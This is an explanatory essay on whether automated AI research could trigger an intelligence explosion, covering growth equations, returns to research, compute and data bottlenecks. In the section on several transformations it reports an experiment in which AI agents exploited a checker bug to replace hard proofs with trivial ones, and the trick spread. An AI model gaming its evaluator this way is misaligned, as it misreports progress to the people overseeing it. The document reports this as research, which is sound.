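Thorstad is willing to assume that minds can differ in general intelligence. The AI researcher François Chollet rejected this assumption in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He held that intelligence is always situational. A brain works as part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, and can't do much without the rest of it. A human brain in the body of an octopus would probably cope badly on the seabed. A child who grows up without human company doesn't learn to talk.

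Chollet also thought that a mind's surroundings usually limit what it achieves. People with extremely high IQ scores rarely do anything extraordinary, and those who do solve great problems depend on their time and place. No individual human has designed an intelligence greater than their own. In his view, if anything does, it will be civilisation as a whole, working over generations, and a somewhat cleverer brain would add little to that work.

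Chollet then pointed out that self-improving systems, such as science, already exist. Science produces instruments and software that make scientists more productive, and it attracts ever more people and money. He reckoned that the resulting progress has been roughly linear, because each field gets harder and researchers struggle more to keep up with one another's work.

Yudkowsky replied the same year. He noted that chimpanzees raised among humans don't become engineers, so the brain must matter a great deal even when the surroundings are the same. He also rejected Chollet's use of a mathematical theorem that no problem-solving method beats any other on average across all possible problems. The theorem's average includes worlds of pure noise, while the actual world has regularities that a good learner can exploit almost anywhere.

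Chollet's argument is most convincing against the scenario Yudkowsky preferred, in which one program thinks its way to superintelligence more or less alone. It is weaker against a scenario in which a company puts millions of AIs to work as researchers, using its existing computers, data, money and customers. Those AIs would start with the culture that Chollet considers essential, because developers train them on it. They would still have to wait for anything their surroundings could not provide quickly, such as the results of physical experiments.

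### Capability and impact

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, focus less on how capable AI becomes than on what people do with it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish four stages: the invention of new AI methods, the development of products that use them, the first adoption of those products, and their spread through the economy. They argue that each stage has its own pace, and that inventing methods faster does little to speed up the spread of products. They expect the economic and social effects of AI to take decades.

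Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little when they simply replaced the steam engine with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and changed how people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect even slower adoption where mistakes can kill. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when independent researchers checked it in a hospital. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Finding such flaws takes time and makes hospitals cautious about the next tool.

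When Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, they mean that it will affect the world through the usual slow process of adoption, and that people can control it by ordinary means such as audits, access limits and regulation. Genewein and colleagues describe this as the view that AI will have profound effects, but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones. They understate the view, because it counts electricity as a normal technology too. In later replies to critics, Narayanan and Kapoor stressed that "normal" does not mean trivial or predictable.

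Critics, including people who worked on *AI 2027*, answered that AI is already spreading much faster than electricity did. Doctors, lawyers and programmers started using chatbots before their employers had a policy on them. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that trying a chatbot is very different from reorganising a hospital around one, and that the number of users is a poor measure of how much the work has changed. Both sides could be right, since people can start using a tool long before their workplace is reorganised around it. But redesigning a factory requires new walls and machines, while an AI that could do a whole office job might need little more than a login. In that case, electricity would be a poor guide to how quickly AI will change work.

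Late in 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with several of the *AI 2027* group, including Kokotajlo. They agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until it can really match humans at everything, and that such an AI would not be a normal technology if somebody built and deployed it in the near future. This narrows the dispute considerably. Much of what remains is about whether such an AI is coming soon, which the history of electric motors doesn't help answer.

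Slow adoption is also a weak objection to an explosion that begins inside an AI company, because the company can use its own AI without waiting for hospitals or schools to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor give a better reply when they distinguish capability from power. They argue that even a very intelligent system can do only what people and institutions let it do, and they think people can keep limiting that. Whether they are right depends on how well the limits hold against a system much better than its overseers at finding ways around them.

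### Several transformations instead of one

Genewein and colleagues take no side between an explosion and a plateau. They set out four routes from AGI to superintelligence and list what could block each one. The routes can run in parallel, and progress on one can speed up the others.

One route to superintelligence is more computing power. Even if no single AI ever gets beyond the human level, companies might run millions or billions of them, each much faster than a person. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that this would be a step from AGI to superintelligence, but they are less sure that anyone could keep up the necessary investment for long enough. A second route is a new method of building AI, which may also turn out to be necessary, but nobody can forecast it.

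The third route is organisation. People achieve far more in groups than alone, and AI groups would have advantages that human ones lack. The head of a large company can't talk to every employee, so companies need layers of managers, but an AI in charge of other AIs might not need them. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether copies of one model could be as varied as a group of human specialists.

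The last route is recursive self-improvement, usually pictured as an AI rewriting its own code. They broaden this to three kinds, by analogy with human history. An AI can improve the code and designs of its successors, much as evolution changed human genes. It can also produce proofs, tools and worked examples that later systems learn from, as people learn from books. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became superhuman at chess this second way, learning from games against itself while its design stayed the same. And AIs can divide up their work, which frees resources for more AIs and further specialisation. Genewein and colleagues observe that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to hunt or farm to survive.

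Possible obstacles to an intelligence explosion include a shortage of data, the money and natural resources required, the limits of today's neural networks, the rising difficulty of research, difficulty forming new concepts, difficulty judging superhuman work, and a deliberate slowdown. Few of these would block every route. A shortage of money or energy would badly hurt efforts to build ever larger systems, but would matter less if the gains came from better algorithms.

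Genewein and colleagues are more optimistic than Thorstad about overcoming the rising difficulty of research. Chip companies needed decades to increase their research effort eighteenfold. They estimate that effective computing power, which counts both more hardware and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a company could have eighteen times as many AI researchers after about fifteen months, for about the same cost. They admit that this accounts only for the thinking, and that the researchers would still have to run experiments.

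The worry about new concepts resembles Chollet's. Genewein and colleagues consider it highly improbable that a language model trained on as much text as today's models, but only text from before Newton, could reason its way to general relativity. If today's AI mostly recombines concepts that people have already formed, its progress may slow once it has mastered everything humans know, because it would have to test new concepts against the physical world. Even so, a large group of AIs, each stuck near human level, might do superhuman work together.

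Judging the work is a more immediate problem. An AI can improve itself only if there is a way to tell which changes are improvements, and people may no longer be able to judge this once AI surpasses them. In one experiment that Genewein and colleagues describe, a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures, and a program checked their proofs. When the problems got too hard, one agent found a bug that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, although some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers. The program counted the cheating as progress. A self-improvement loop with a flawed judge could likewise raise its scores for a long time without improving the AI.

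Genewein and colleagues conclude that AGI may bring a series of transformations, as AI produces breakthroughs in one field after another, rather than one great change that society then adjusts to. Some of these could come even if the best AI stopped improving. If the cost of running a given AI system fell fourfold a year, a rate they call conservative, a task that needs a billion dollars of computing today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand dollars in ten. Almost anyone could then afford work that only the richest companies can pay for now.

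This middle picture is easier to defend than either extreme, partly because it claims less. Its proponents say that continued acceleration "cannot be ruled out", and they leave open how much each obstacle matters. They also explain why the question is hard to settle early. If AI's help and the difficulty of research both grow exponentially, a small difference between the two rates decides the outcome, and that difference is very hard to measure at the start.

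## When self-improvement accelerates: the mathematics

Each improvement in AI software adds to the research effort available for the next one, but it also uses up an idea, and the next idea is usually harder to find. Charles Jones developed an equation for weighing these two effects in 1995, to explain how research drives economic growth. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI research. For simplicity, they leave out shortages of computing and data, so their results describe the feedback loop without those limits.

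### The growth equation

Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the amount of research effort. The equation is

d*A*/d*t* = *A*<sup>1−β</sup> × *E*<sup>λ</sup>

The left-hand side is the speed at which software quality rises. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help when they all work at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ is 0.5, because researchers duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating.

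The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*, which gives the growth rate of software quality:

growth rate = *E*<sup>λ</sup> ÷ *A*<sup>β</sup>

If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate of software quality halves each time quality doubles. A company can maintain its growth rate only by hiring, and if λ is 0.5, it must quadruple its researchers each time quality doubles.

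Full automation removes the need to hire. If a new algorithm halves the computing that a model needs to run, the company can run twice as many copies on the same hardware, so doubling *A* doubles *E*. Other improvements make the models more capable instead of cheaper. For these, Chan and colleagues assume that doubling the efficiency of training is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers, which they admit is questionable. In both cases *E* is proportional to *A*, and the growth rate becomes

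growth rate = *c* × *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>

where *c* is a constant. Each doubling of software quality now multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>λ</sup>, because there are more researchers, and divides it by 2<sup>β</sup>, because ideas are harder to find. The outcome depends on which exponent is larger, or equivalently on whether *r* = λ/β is above or below 1.

If *r* is below 1, software keeps improving, with no ceiling in the equation, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If *r* is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and progress accelerates.

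The ratio *r* also describes progress while people still do the research. If research effort grows at a steady rate, software quality settles into doubling *r* times for every doubling of effort. Researchers can therefore try to estimate *r* from historical data before any of the research is automated.

### From 17 months to never

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of very uncertain estimates for three areas of AI research. That makes *r* about 1.39 and λ − β equal to 0.39. They then calculate how long it would take for progress to become ten times as fast:

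1. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>0.39</sup>, or about 1.31.
2. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.
3. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after log<sub>2</sub>(10) ÷ 0.39, or about 8.5 doublings.
4. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly how long the computing needed for training has recently taken to halve through better software. Nine doublings then take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76<sup>9</sup>) ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

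The tenth doubling would take less than two weeks and the twentieth less than a day. The infinite series sums to 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about 19 months. So the formula reaches infinity less than two months after progress becomes ten times as fast.

The result is very different if *r* is lower. In the table, only λ changes; β stays at 1.01 and the first doubling still takes 4.5 months.

| λ | *r* | Length of each doubling | Time for nine doublings | Growth rate after nine doublings |
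|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.39 | 76% of the last | 17 months | 11 times the starting rate |
| 1.01 | 1.00 | same as the last | 40.5 months | unchanged |
| 0.81 | 0.80 | 115% of the last | 75 months | 29% of the starting rate |

If *r* is 0.80 and everything else about the AI and the company is unchanged, the same gain takes more than six years, and progress is slower at the end than at the start.

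The ratio *r* determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference λ − β determines how quickly. If both exponents were half as large (0.70 and 0.505), *r* would still be 1.39, but each doubling would take 87% as long as the last instead of 76%. Progress would then take about 32 months to become ten times as fast. The ratio can be estimated from historical growth rates much more precisely than the two exponents separately, so a forecast of when an explosion would happen is less reliable than a forecast of whether it would.

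The calculation also starts from today's pace of progress, so it leaves out the jump in speed that full automation might bring. If that jump made progress ten times as fast, every duration in the table would be a tenth as long. Even with *r* at 0.80, nine doublings would then take about seven and a half months, compared with more than three years at today's pace. That would count as an intelligence explosion in the looser sense, even though progress would be slowing throughout.

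### Why the curve never reaches infinity

Software can't improve without limit on fixed hardware, so *r* must eventually fall below 1. The formula reaches infinity partly because it assumes that an improvement speeds up research the moment someone makes it. In reality, developers have to test the improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work, which would take time even if software had no limit.

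In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls the time one pass through the loop takes the *generation time*. He illustrates it with the howl of a microphone placed too near its loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises in steps a tenth of a second long. Those steps are short enough that engineers can treat the rise as smooth, but in AI research a step can last months.

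If every generation of self-improvement takes the same time, capability can't become infinite by any given date, because only finitely many generations fit before then and each adds a finite amount. Suppose capability starts at 2 and each generation adds the square of the current value. Capability rises to 6, then 42, then 1,806, then about 3.3 million. If a generation takes three months, that is a more than millionfold increase in a year. The smooth version of the same rule, d*A*/d*t* = *A*<sup>2</sup>, reaches infinity after six weeks, when the stepwise version is only halfway through its first generation.

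The same correction changes the 17-month example. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. Suppose the gains from research sped up further research only once every three months, and research ran at a fixed speed in between. After 18 months, software would be about 18 times as good as at the start, compared with about 1,900 times under the smooth formula. The nine doublings would take 30 months instead of 17, though software would still improve fivefold in the last three months.

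For capability to reach infinity by some date, the AI would have to go round the loop infinitely many times before then. This is possible only if the generation times shrink towards zero fast enough that their sum is finite. The sum is finite if each generation takes half as long as the last, but if the generations take 1 month, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, it grows without limit. Ord proves that a process of this kind reaches infinity in finite time if and only if the generation times have a finite sum and capability has no upper bound.

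Whether self-improvement reaches infinity in a finite time depends mainly on how quickly the rounds of improvement get shorter. If they shorten fast enough, adding the same small amount each round is sufficient, but if they shorten too slowly, no gain per round is large enough. Solomonoff's early model reached infinity because it assumed that each doubling of computer speed halved the time taken by the whole improvement cycle. But engineers can't keep shortening the time it takes to design, build and install new chips.

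Ord thinks it highly unlikely that any important loop could get arbitrarily short. Replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, and improving the main stage of a model's training takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around it, such as the code that lets it use tools, in seconds. But that software is a small part of what makes the AI good at research, and the gains would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same.

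He sketches what might happen instead. Progress starts at the pace of human research. It accelerates as AI takes over more of the work and each cycle of improvement speeds up from human to machine pace. Once the cycles can't get any shorter, progress continues at a steady exponential rate, though much faster than before. It levels off when the AI approaches some limit of its design, data or hardware. Progress accelerates only in the second period, but that period could still cover a very large improvement.

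So growth can be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity on a particular date. Suppose capability grows by 10% in the first month, and the monthly growth rate then rises by 10 percentage points each month. By the end of a year, capability has risen about 300-fold and is growing by 120% a month, but it is finite on every future date. In the equation that Chan and colleagues use, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity on a particular date. Once the steps have a minimum length, such growth normally stays finite on every date. Ord also points out that no finite stretch of data can show which kind of growth is under way, because the difference lies in what happens later. He suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times.

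Some measures of ability could reach infinity through ordinary improvement. If an AI makes one mistake a day, then one a month, then none at all, its average time between mistakes becomes infinite, but its accuracy has only risen to 100%. A graph of the time between mistakes would shoot upwards, while a graph of accuracy would flatten. We could learn little from either graph about whether the AI could do harder work than before.

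Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion about delays from a different model. The model's reproduction number works like *k* in Yudkowsky's reactor example but also accounts for research getting harder. If it is above 1, gains in AI research ability grow from round to round. In the simplest version of the model, adding money, computing or human researchers speeds up progress but doesn't change the reproduction number. Fast progress alone therefore doesn't show that AI is amplifying its own improvement, and amplification can begin before anyone notices progress speeding up.

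The time round the loop limits how quickly gains can multiply, however fast the research goes. If the reproduction number is 2 and the loop takes six months, an extra gain can double at most every six months. Burtsev also shows that several companies can cross the threshold together when none would cross it alone. If each of two companies gets back 0.6 of a gain from its own loop and 0.5 from copying the other, gains would fade in either loop alone, but the two together return 1.1 of each gain. An estimate based on a single company's records could miss this.

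### How many researchers can work at once

Delays limit how soon an improvement can help. Another problem is that the growth equation doesn't limit how many researchers can work usefully at once. In the equation, doubling their number always speeds up progress by the same factor, whether the company goes from ten researchers to twenty or from ten million to twenty million.

The 17-month example shows how far this assumption can go wrong. With λ at 1.40, doubling the workforce multiplies the speed of progress by 2.6, which is odd because extra researchers usually get in each other's way. A workforce about 1,200 times as large would double software quality in ten minutes, and a company that went from several thousand human researchers to 20 million artificial ones would have grown its workforce by even more. Chan and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, because their calculation starts at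 today's pace. They also warn that economists have tested such models only against growth of a few per cent a year.

Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research institute Epoch AI, proposes a remedy in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He starts from a difference between making things and discovering them. Two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two teams that write the same paper have produced only one paper. More researchers, human or machine, help only if they can divide the work into different tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

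Trammell imagines a factory where robots build robots. However many engineers join the staff, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find a change, make it, test it and then look for the next one. A very accurate simulator would let them test many changes at once. He calls such tools "parallelization technology" and adds them to the equation. Useful research effort then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using many of them at once.

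If this technology improves at least as fast as the number of researchers grows, an *r* above 1 still leads to an explosion. If it improves more slowly, but faster than AI software in general, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it can only keep up with ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it keep accelerating. An *r* above 1 therefore no longer guarantees continued acceleration in this model, though an *r* below 1 still rules it out.

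Two things limit how much AI research can be done in parallel. Many experiments have steps that must wait for earlier ones, so extra hardware lets a company run more experiments but doesn't make each one finish sooner. A million researchers would also need a million useful things to do and a way to learn from each other's results. Artificial researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, because a new copy can start with everything an existing copy knows. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain, but continued growth in the workforce could eventually offset it.

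Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably lead to an explosion of technology. Automated researchers could become more intelligent as well as more numerous, and they wouldn't leave to found rival companies. With enough investment, they might also think in more varied ways than people do. He objects to forecasts that depend on research scaling without limit, because hardly anyone has measured how it scales. To help measure this, researchers could give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time and see at what size the extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

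### When people still do part of the research

The analysis so far assumes that AI does all the research. But the loop may become strong enough to accelerate before AI can do everything, or people may never hand over all the tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research in which people always do some of the tasks. It separates two kinds of improvement that *A* combines: how much work AI does with a given amount of computing, and what share of research tasks it can do. Doubling the first helps only with tasks that AI can already do.

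Cunningham and colleagues have a more general condition that works for any degree of automation. It uses *elasticities*. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. Suppose algorithms become 1% more efficient, while the number of people and the amount of hardware stay fixed, and follow the effects round the loop:

1. Better algorithms make AI more capable. Suppose capability rises by *x*%.
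2. More capable AI adds to research effort. If each 1% of capability adds *y*% to research effort, effort rises by *xy*%.
3. The extra effort raises the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by λ*xy*%.
4. Meanwhile, the next ideas have become harder to find, which lowers that growth rate by β%.

Progress accelerates if the gain in step 3 is larger than the loss in step 4, so that λ*xy* is greater than β. Dividing by β gives the condition:

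return to research (λ/β) × response of research effort to capability (*y*) × response of capability to algorithms (*x*) > 1

With full automation, in the simple version above, a 1% improvement in software raises research effort by exactly 1%. The last two factors then multiply to 1, and the condition reduces to λ/β > 1. With partial automation, the product of the last two factors is usually smaller, so the return to research must be further above 1. If the return is 1.25, a 1% improvement in algorithms has to raise research effort by more than 0.8%.

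How strongly research effort responds to capability is the hardest of the three to measure. Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating it from what companies buy. If a company spends its money sensibly and a tenth of its research budget goes on running AI, then 1% more AI labour should add about 0.1% to its total research effort. The loop can therefore be weak even when every engineer uses AI all day. It should get stronger as companies spend more of their budgets on running AI researchers, and it could pass the threshold before AI has replaced every human researcher. Cunningham and colleagues make a very rough calculation that the loop is currently below the threshold but getting stronger.

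Their "return to research" looks the same as *r* but usually covers all research inputs, including human researchers, AI researchers and the hardware for experiments. Chan and colleagues count only labour, because they want to know what happens when the hardware stays fixed. Suppose doubling every input doubles research effort, and labour accounts for 40% of the spending. A 1% increase in labour alone then raises research effort by about 0.4%, so a return of 1.25 on all inputs becomes 0.5 on labour.

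An estimated return above 1 is therefore weak evidence for an explosion on fixed hardware, unless the estimate counts labour alone. The opposite mistake is to use a labour-only *r* in Cunningham and colleagues' condition, which counts the limited role of AI labour twice because the condition's middle factor already includes it.

The condition can also hold for a while and then fail. Suppose AI can make only half of the training process more efficient, and that half accounts for half the cost. Even if AI cut the cost of that half by a factor of 100, the total would fall only by about half. Progress would be fast while that cost was falling, then slow sharply. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt" and think such spurts are likely, because AI will probably be better at improving some parts of its own training than others.

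### Money and hardware

If the hardware doesn't stay fixed, there are more feedback loops. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, which produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues note that this is already happening inside AI companies, and it could also work through the whole economy if AI raises output. In principle, such a loop could accelerate progress without better algorithms, because the revenue would pay for larger training runs. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that growth becomes explosive if the loops through technology and the economy are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if neither would be enough alone. In their simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other fields leads to infinite growth within six years. Tasks that are hard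 to automate don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough. But hardware improves slowly, so the hardware loop could repeat only a few times in six years, and Ord's objection to infinite growth applies especially strongly.

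## What could slow or stop the feedback loop

An intelligence explosion on fixed hardware requires that *r*, the returns to research effort, stay above 1 and that nothing else research needs run short. Researchers have estimated *r* from the history of AI and have tried to measure some of the possible shortages, but there is almost no data on others.

### Ideas that get harder to find

AI researchers have already made some of the easiest discoveries, such as removing duplicated text from training data and choosing the right model size for a given amount of computing. The remaining discoveries are likely to be harder.

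*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, contains the best-known measurements of how much research progress requires. As Chan and colleagues report, fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed more and more research to keep up the same rate of progress.

Ideas can get much harder to find while *r* stays above 1, so rising difficulty alone doesn't settle the question, though people often cite it as evidence against an explosion. For example, the eighteenfold rise in computer chip research that Thorstad cited, between 1971 and 2014, is just over four doublings of effort. If capacity doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times in the same period, or about five times for each doubling of effort. This doesn't mean that *r* is 5 for AI, since chips are a different technology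 and chip research also relied on better equipment.

For AI itself, Chan and colleagues rely on *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Its central estimate of *r* is 1.89 for language models (90% interval 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09). The interval for a third area of AI research is 0.38 to 2.71. All three central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9, but only the interval for language models is entirely above 1.

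Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each area, so their estimate of *r* depends on where they drew each area's boundaries. Suppose software quality doubled six times while the number of authors doubled four times, which makes *r* 1.5. If some of the progress came from a neighbouring field that was growing faster, the true workforce might have doubled six times, and *r* would be only 1. If the neighbouring field was growing more slowly, the true *r* would be above 1.5.

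A more serious problem is that AI companies were also buying far more hardware during those years. Some of the software gains would have been smaller, or impossible, without it, so an estimate that credits all of them to researchers overstates what *r* would be on fixed hardware. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this, but also give reasons *r* could be higher than the estimates. Most estimates cover only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, and leave out later training and better tools. Smarter AI researchers might also contribute more than a larger number of mediocre ones.

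Most estimates of *r* for AI are also based on how cheaply developers can *train* a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can employ depends on how cheaply it can *run* one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* tries to correct for this by pooling four estimates of efficiency gains, giving the most weight to one based on running costs. It concludes that the same hardware does about 2.5 times as much AI work each year. Staff at the leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. Converted into doublings, these rates give an *r* of 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52).

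The four estimates differ widely. The highest is a 3.2-fold gain each year, based on the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a science test. The lowest is a gain of 9%. Used alone, the highest would make *r* about 1.4 and the lowest about 0.1. In the paper's simulations, uncertainty about this rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, more than all the other inputs together. AI companies could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how fast their models are getting cheaper to run at a fixed level of ability. They would also need to say how they divide their research budgets between people, experiments and running AI.

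All these figures describe research done mostly by people, and AI might run out of ideas sooner. Cunningham and colleagues report a test by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. People could make training 1% faster with roughly $2,500 worth of work. The agents' first improvements cost less, but their progress had almost stopped after a few thousand dollars. The result comes from a single run on one small model, and better agents may keep finding improvements for longer. But if they don't, running a million copies would exhaust the easy ideas a little sooner without getting any further.

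### Computing for experiments

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, so they need hardware as well as time to think. A company that automated its research could do far more thinking but would have the same hardware. The value of the extra thinking would depend on whether it could make up for the shortage of hardware.

Economists call two inputs *substitutes* if plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other, and *complements* if it can't. Thinking and computing would be substitutes if researchers with more time could design much better experiments and reject bad ideas without testing them, but complements if every promising idea still needed a large test.

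Suppose a company starts with one unit of labour, *L*, and one unit of computing, *K*. Here is a simple formula for each case:

- substitutes: research effort = ((√*K* + √*L*) ÷ 2)<sup>2</sup>
- complements: research effort = 2 ÷ (1/*K* + 1/*L*)

Both give a research effort of 1 at the start. The table shows what happens when labour grows and computing doesn't.

| Labour | Research effort if substitutes | Research effort if complements |
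|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 266 | just under 2 |
| 1,000,000 | about 250,000 | just under 2 |

In the right-hand column, no amount of thinking can more than double the research effort. Economists measure this difference with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), which is 2 in the first formula and 0.5 in the second. Inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

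Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that decade, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the two are substitutes, companies should have shifted towards computing enough to raise its share of their spending, and Whitfill and Wu found that they did. The paper's estimate of σ was 2.58, which would make an explosion on fixed hardware at least plausible.

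They then estimated σ again with the same data, but instead of counting units of computing, they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. They did this because researchers might learn little about a much larger model built in 2024 from an experiment that was big enough to be useful in 2014. Each of these experiments had become more expensive, because the models had grown faster than the price of computing had fallen. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they can also run more experiments.

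If σ is below 1, an explosion on fixed hardware could happen only if each discovery made the next so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could set one off without AI. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible.

Neither estimate is reliable. The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing the companies had used for research. They took a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, so the second estimate is of little use for predicting what would happen if it did. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different split for OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, with 10% going to final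 training runs and 90% to experiments. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't matter, but if the true ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong.

Researchers might avoid the bottleneck by learning more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size were informative enough, a company could run a thousand times as many. But one such improvement would only raise the limit, so AI researchers would have to keep getting better at drawing conclusions from small tests. More efficient algorithms don't solve the problem by themselves, because they improve the full-sized model as much as the experiment.

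Even if labour and computing are complements, research can also speed up a lot before it reaches the limit. If the two have equal weight, as in the table, unlimited labour raises research effort at most 2-fold when σ is 0.5, but 16-fold when it is 0.8 and 512-fold when it is 0.9. Sixteen times the research effort might compress several years of progress into months, though it couldn't keep progress accelerating.

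Companies could find out more directly by randomly assigning extra researchers to some teams and extra computing to others, then comparing the results, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour in place of human labour, or asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the people, twice the computing, or both.

### Gains that depend on larger models

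Hardware could also limit progress if better algorithms help mainly in very large training runs. One study of hundreds of language models estimated that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) later tried to work out which inventions were responsible.

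In one experiment, researchers removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time. Most had increased training efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, the tested improvements made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older type of language model that the transformer replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7. Even after including other researchers' estimates for inventions they didn't test, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain in small models.

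In experiments with transformers and LSTMs of various sizes, the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a low standard of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. If the trend held up to the amount of computing that a typical notable model used in 2023, which was less than the best models used, even an early form of transformer would be about 350 times as efficient as an LSTM. A better rule for dividing computing between a larger model and more training text also brought greater gains in large runs.

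Altogether, Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold gain, or nearly twelve doublings. More than ten came from the switch to transformers and the new rule for dividing computing power.

If this is right, much of what looks like steady progress in algorithms came from growth in computing. If a company trained a larger transformer every year without changing the design, its models would become more efficient each year relative to LSTMs of the same size, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The design would be no better than in the company's earlier transformers, yet Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the comparison with LSTMs would show progress of about 63% a year.

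This also explains the lowest of the four efficiency estimates, the gain of 9% a year. It includes only inventions that help equally at every scale, which together gave a 2.6-fold gain over eleven years. If only these inventions worked on fixed hardware, *r* would be about 0.1 and the feedback loop would die out.

That is probably too pessimistic. A company that stopped buying hardware would still have its existing hardware, which is enormous by 2017 standards. If its researchers invented something as useful as the transformer, it would immediately get the full benefit at that scale. It would lose only the extra benefit that old inventions bring as training runs get larger.

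Developers may also have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected more hardware every year. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI working with fixed hardware would look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university researchers already do to some extent. Nobody knows how many such algorithms exist.

The evidence for dependence on scale is limited. The test models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), and the figures for 2023 come from extending the trend to far larger models. The study covers only inventions up to 2023, and its experiments did not test better training data or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Similar tests of newer algorithms at several model sizes would show whether the pattern still holds.

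Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers may miss an invention in small experiments if it helps only in large models, which would worsen the shortage of computing for experiments. But they extrapolated the transformer's advantage in large models from very small ones. If their method is sound, researchers can sometimes use small experiments to predict what will work at full size.

### Running out of data

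Language models learned most of what they know from text on the internet, and the supply of text grows much more slowly than the supply of hardware. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028, the supply of text will grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress.

Developers can already partly make up for a shortage of data in mathematics and programming. A model attempts a problem many times, a computer checks the answers, and the model learns from the attempts that worked. Much of AI research suits this method, because an AI can change a piece of training code, run it and see whether the result improves. In biology, the check may be a slow and expensive laboratory experiment. A shortage of data might therefore do little to slow an AI's progress at AI research while holding back its progress in medicine.

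It is unclear how much past progress depended on better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite one researcher who argues that most progress in algorithms was really progress in data, but also a study that found most new algorithms helped models learn more from the same data. If most progress came from better data, the kind of improvement matters, because filtering bad text out of a training set probably helps only once, while developers could keep making new practice problems and might get AI to help.

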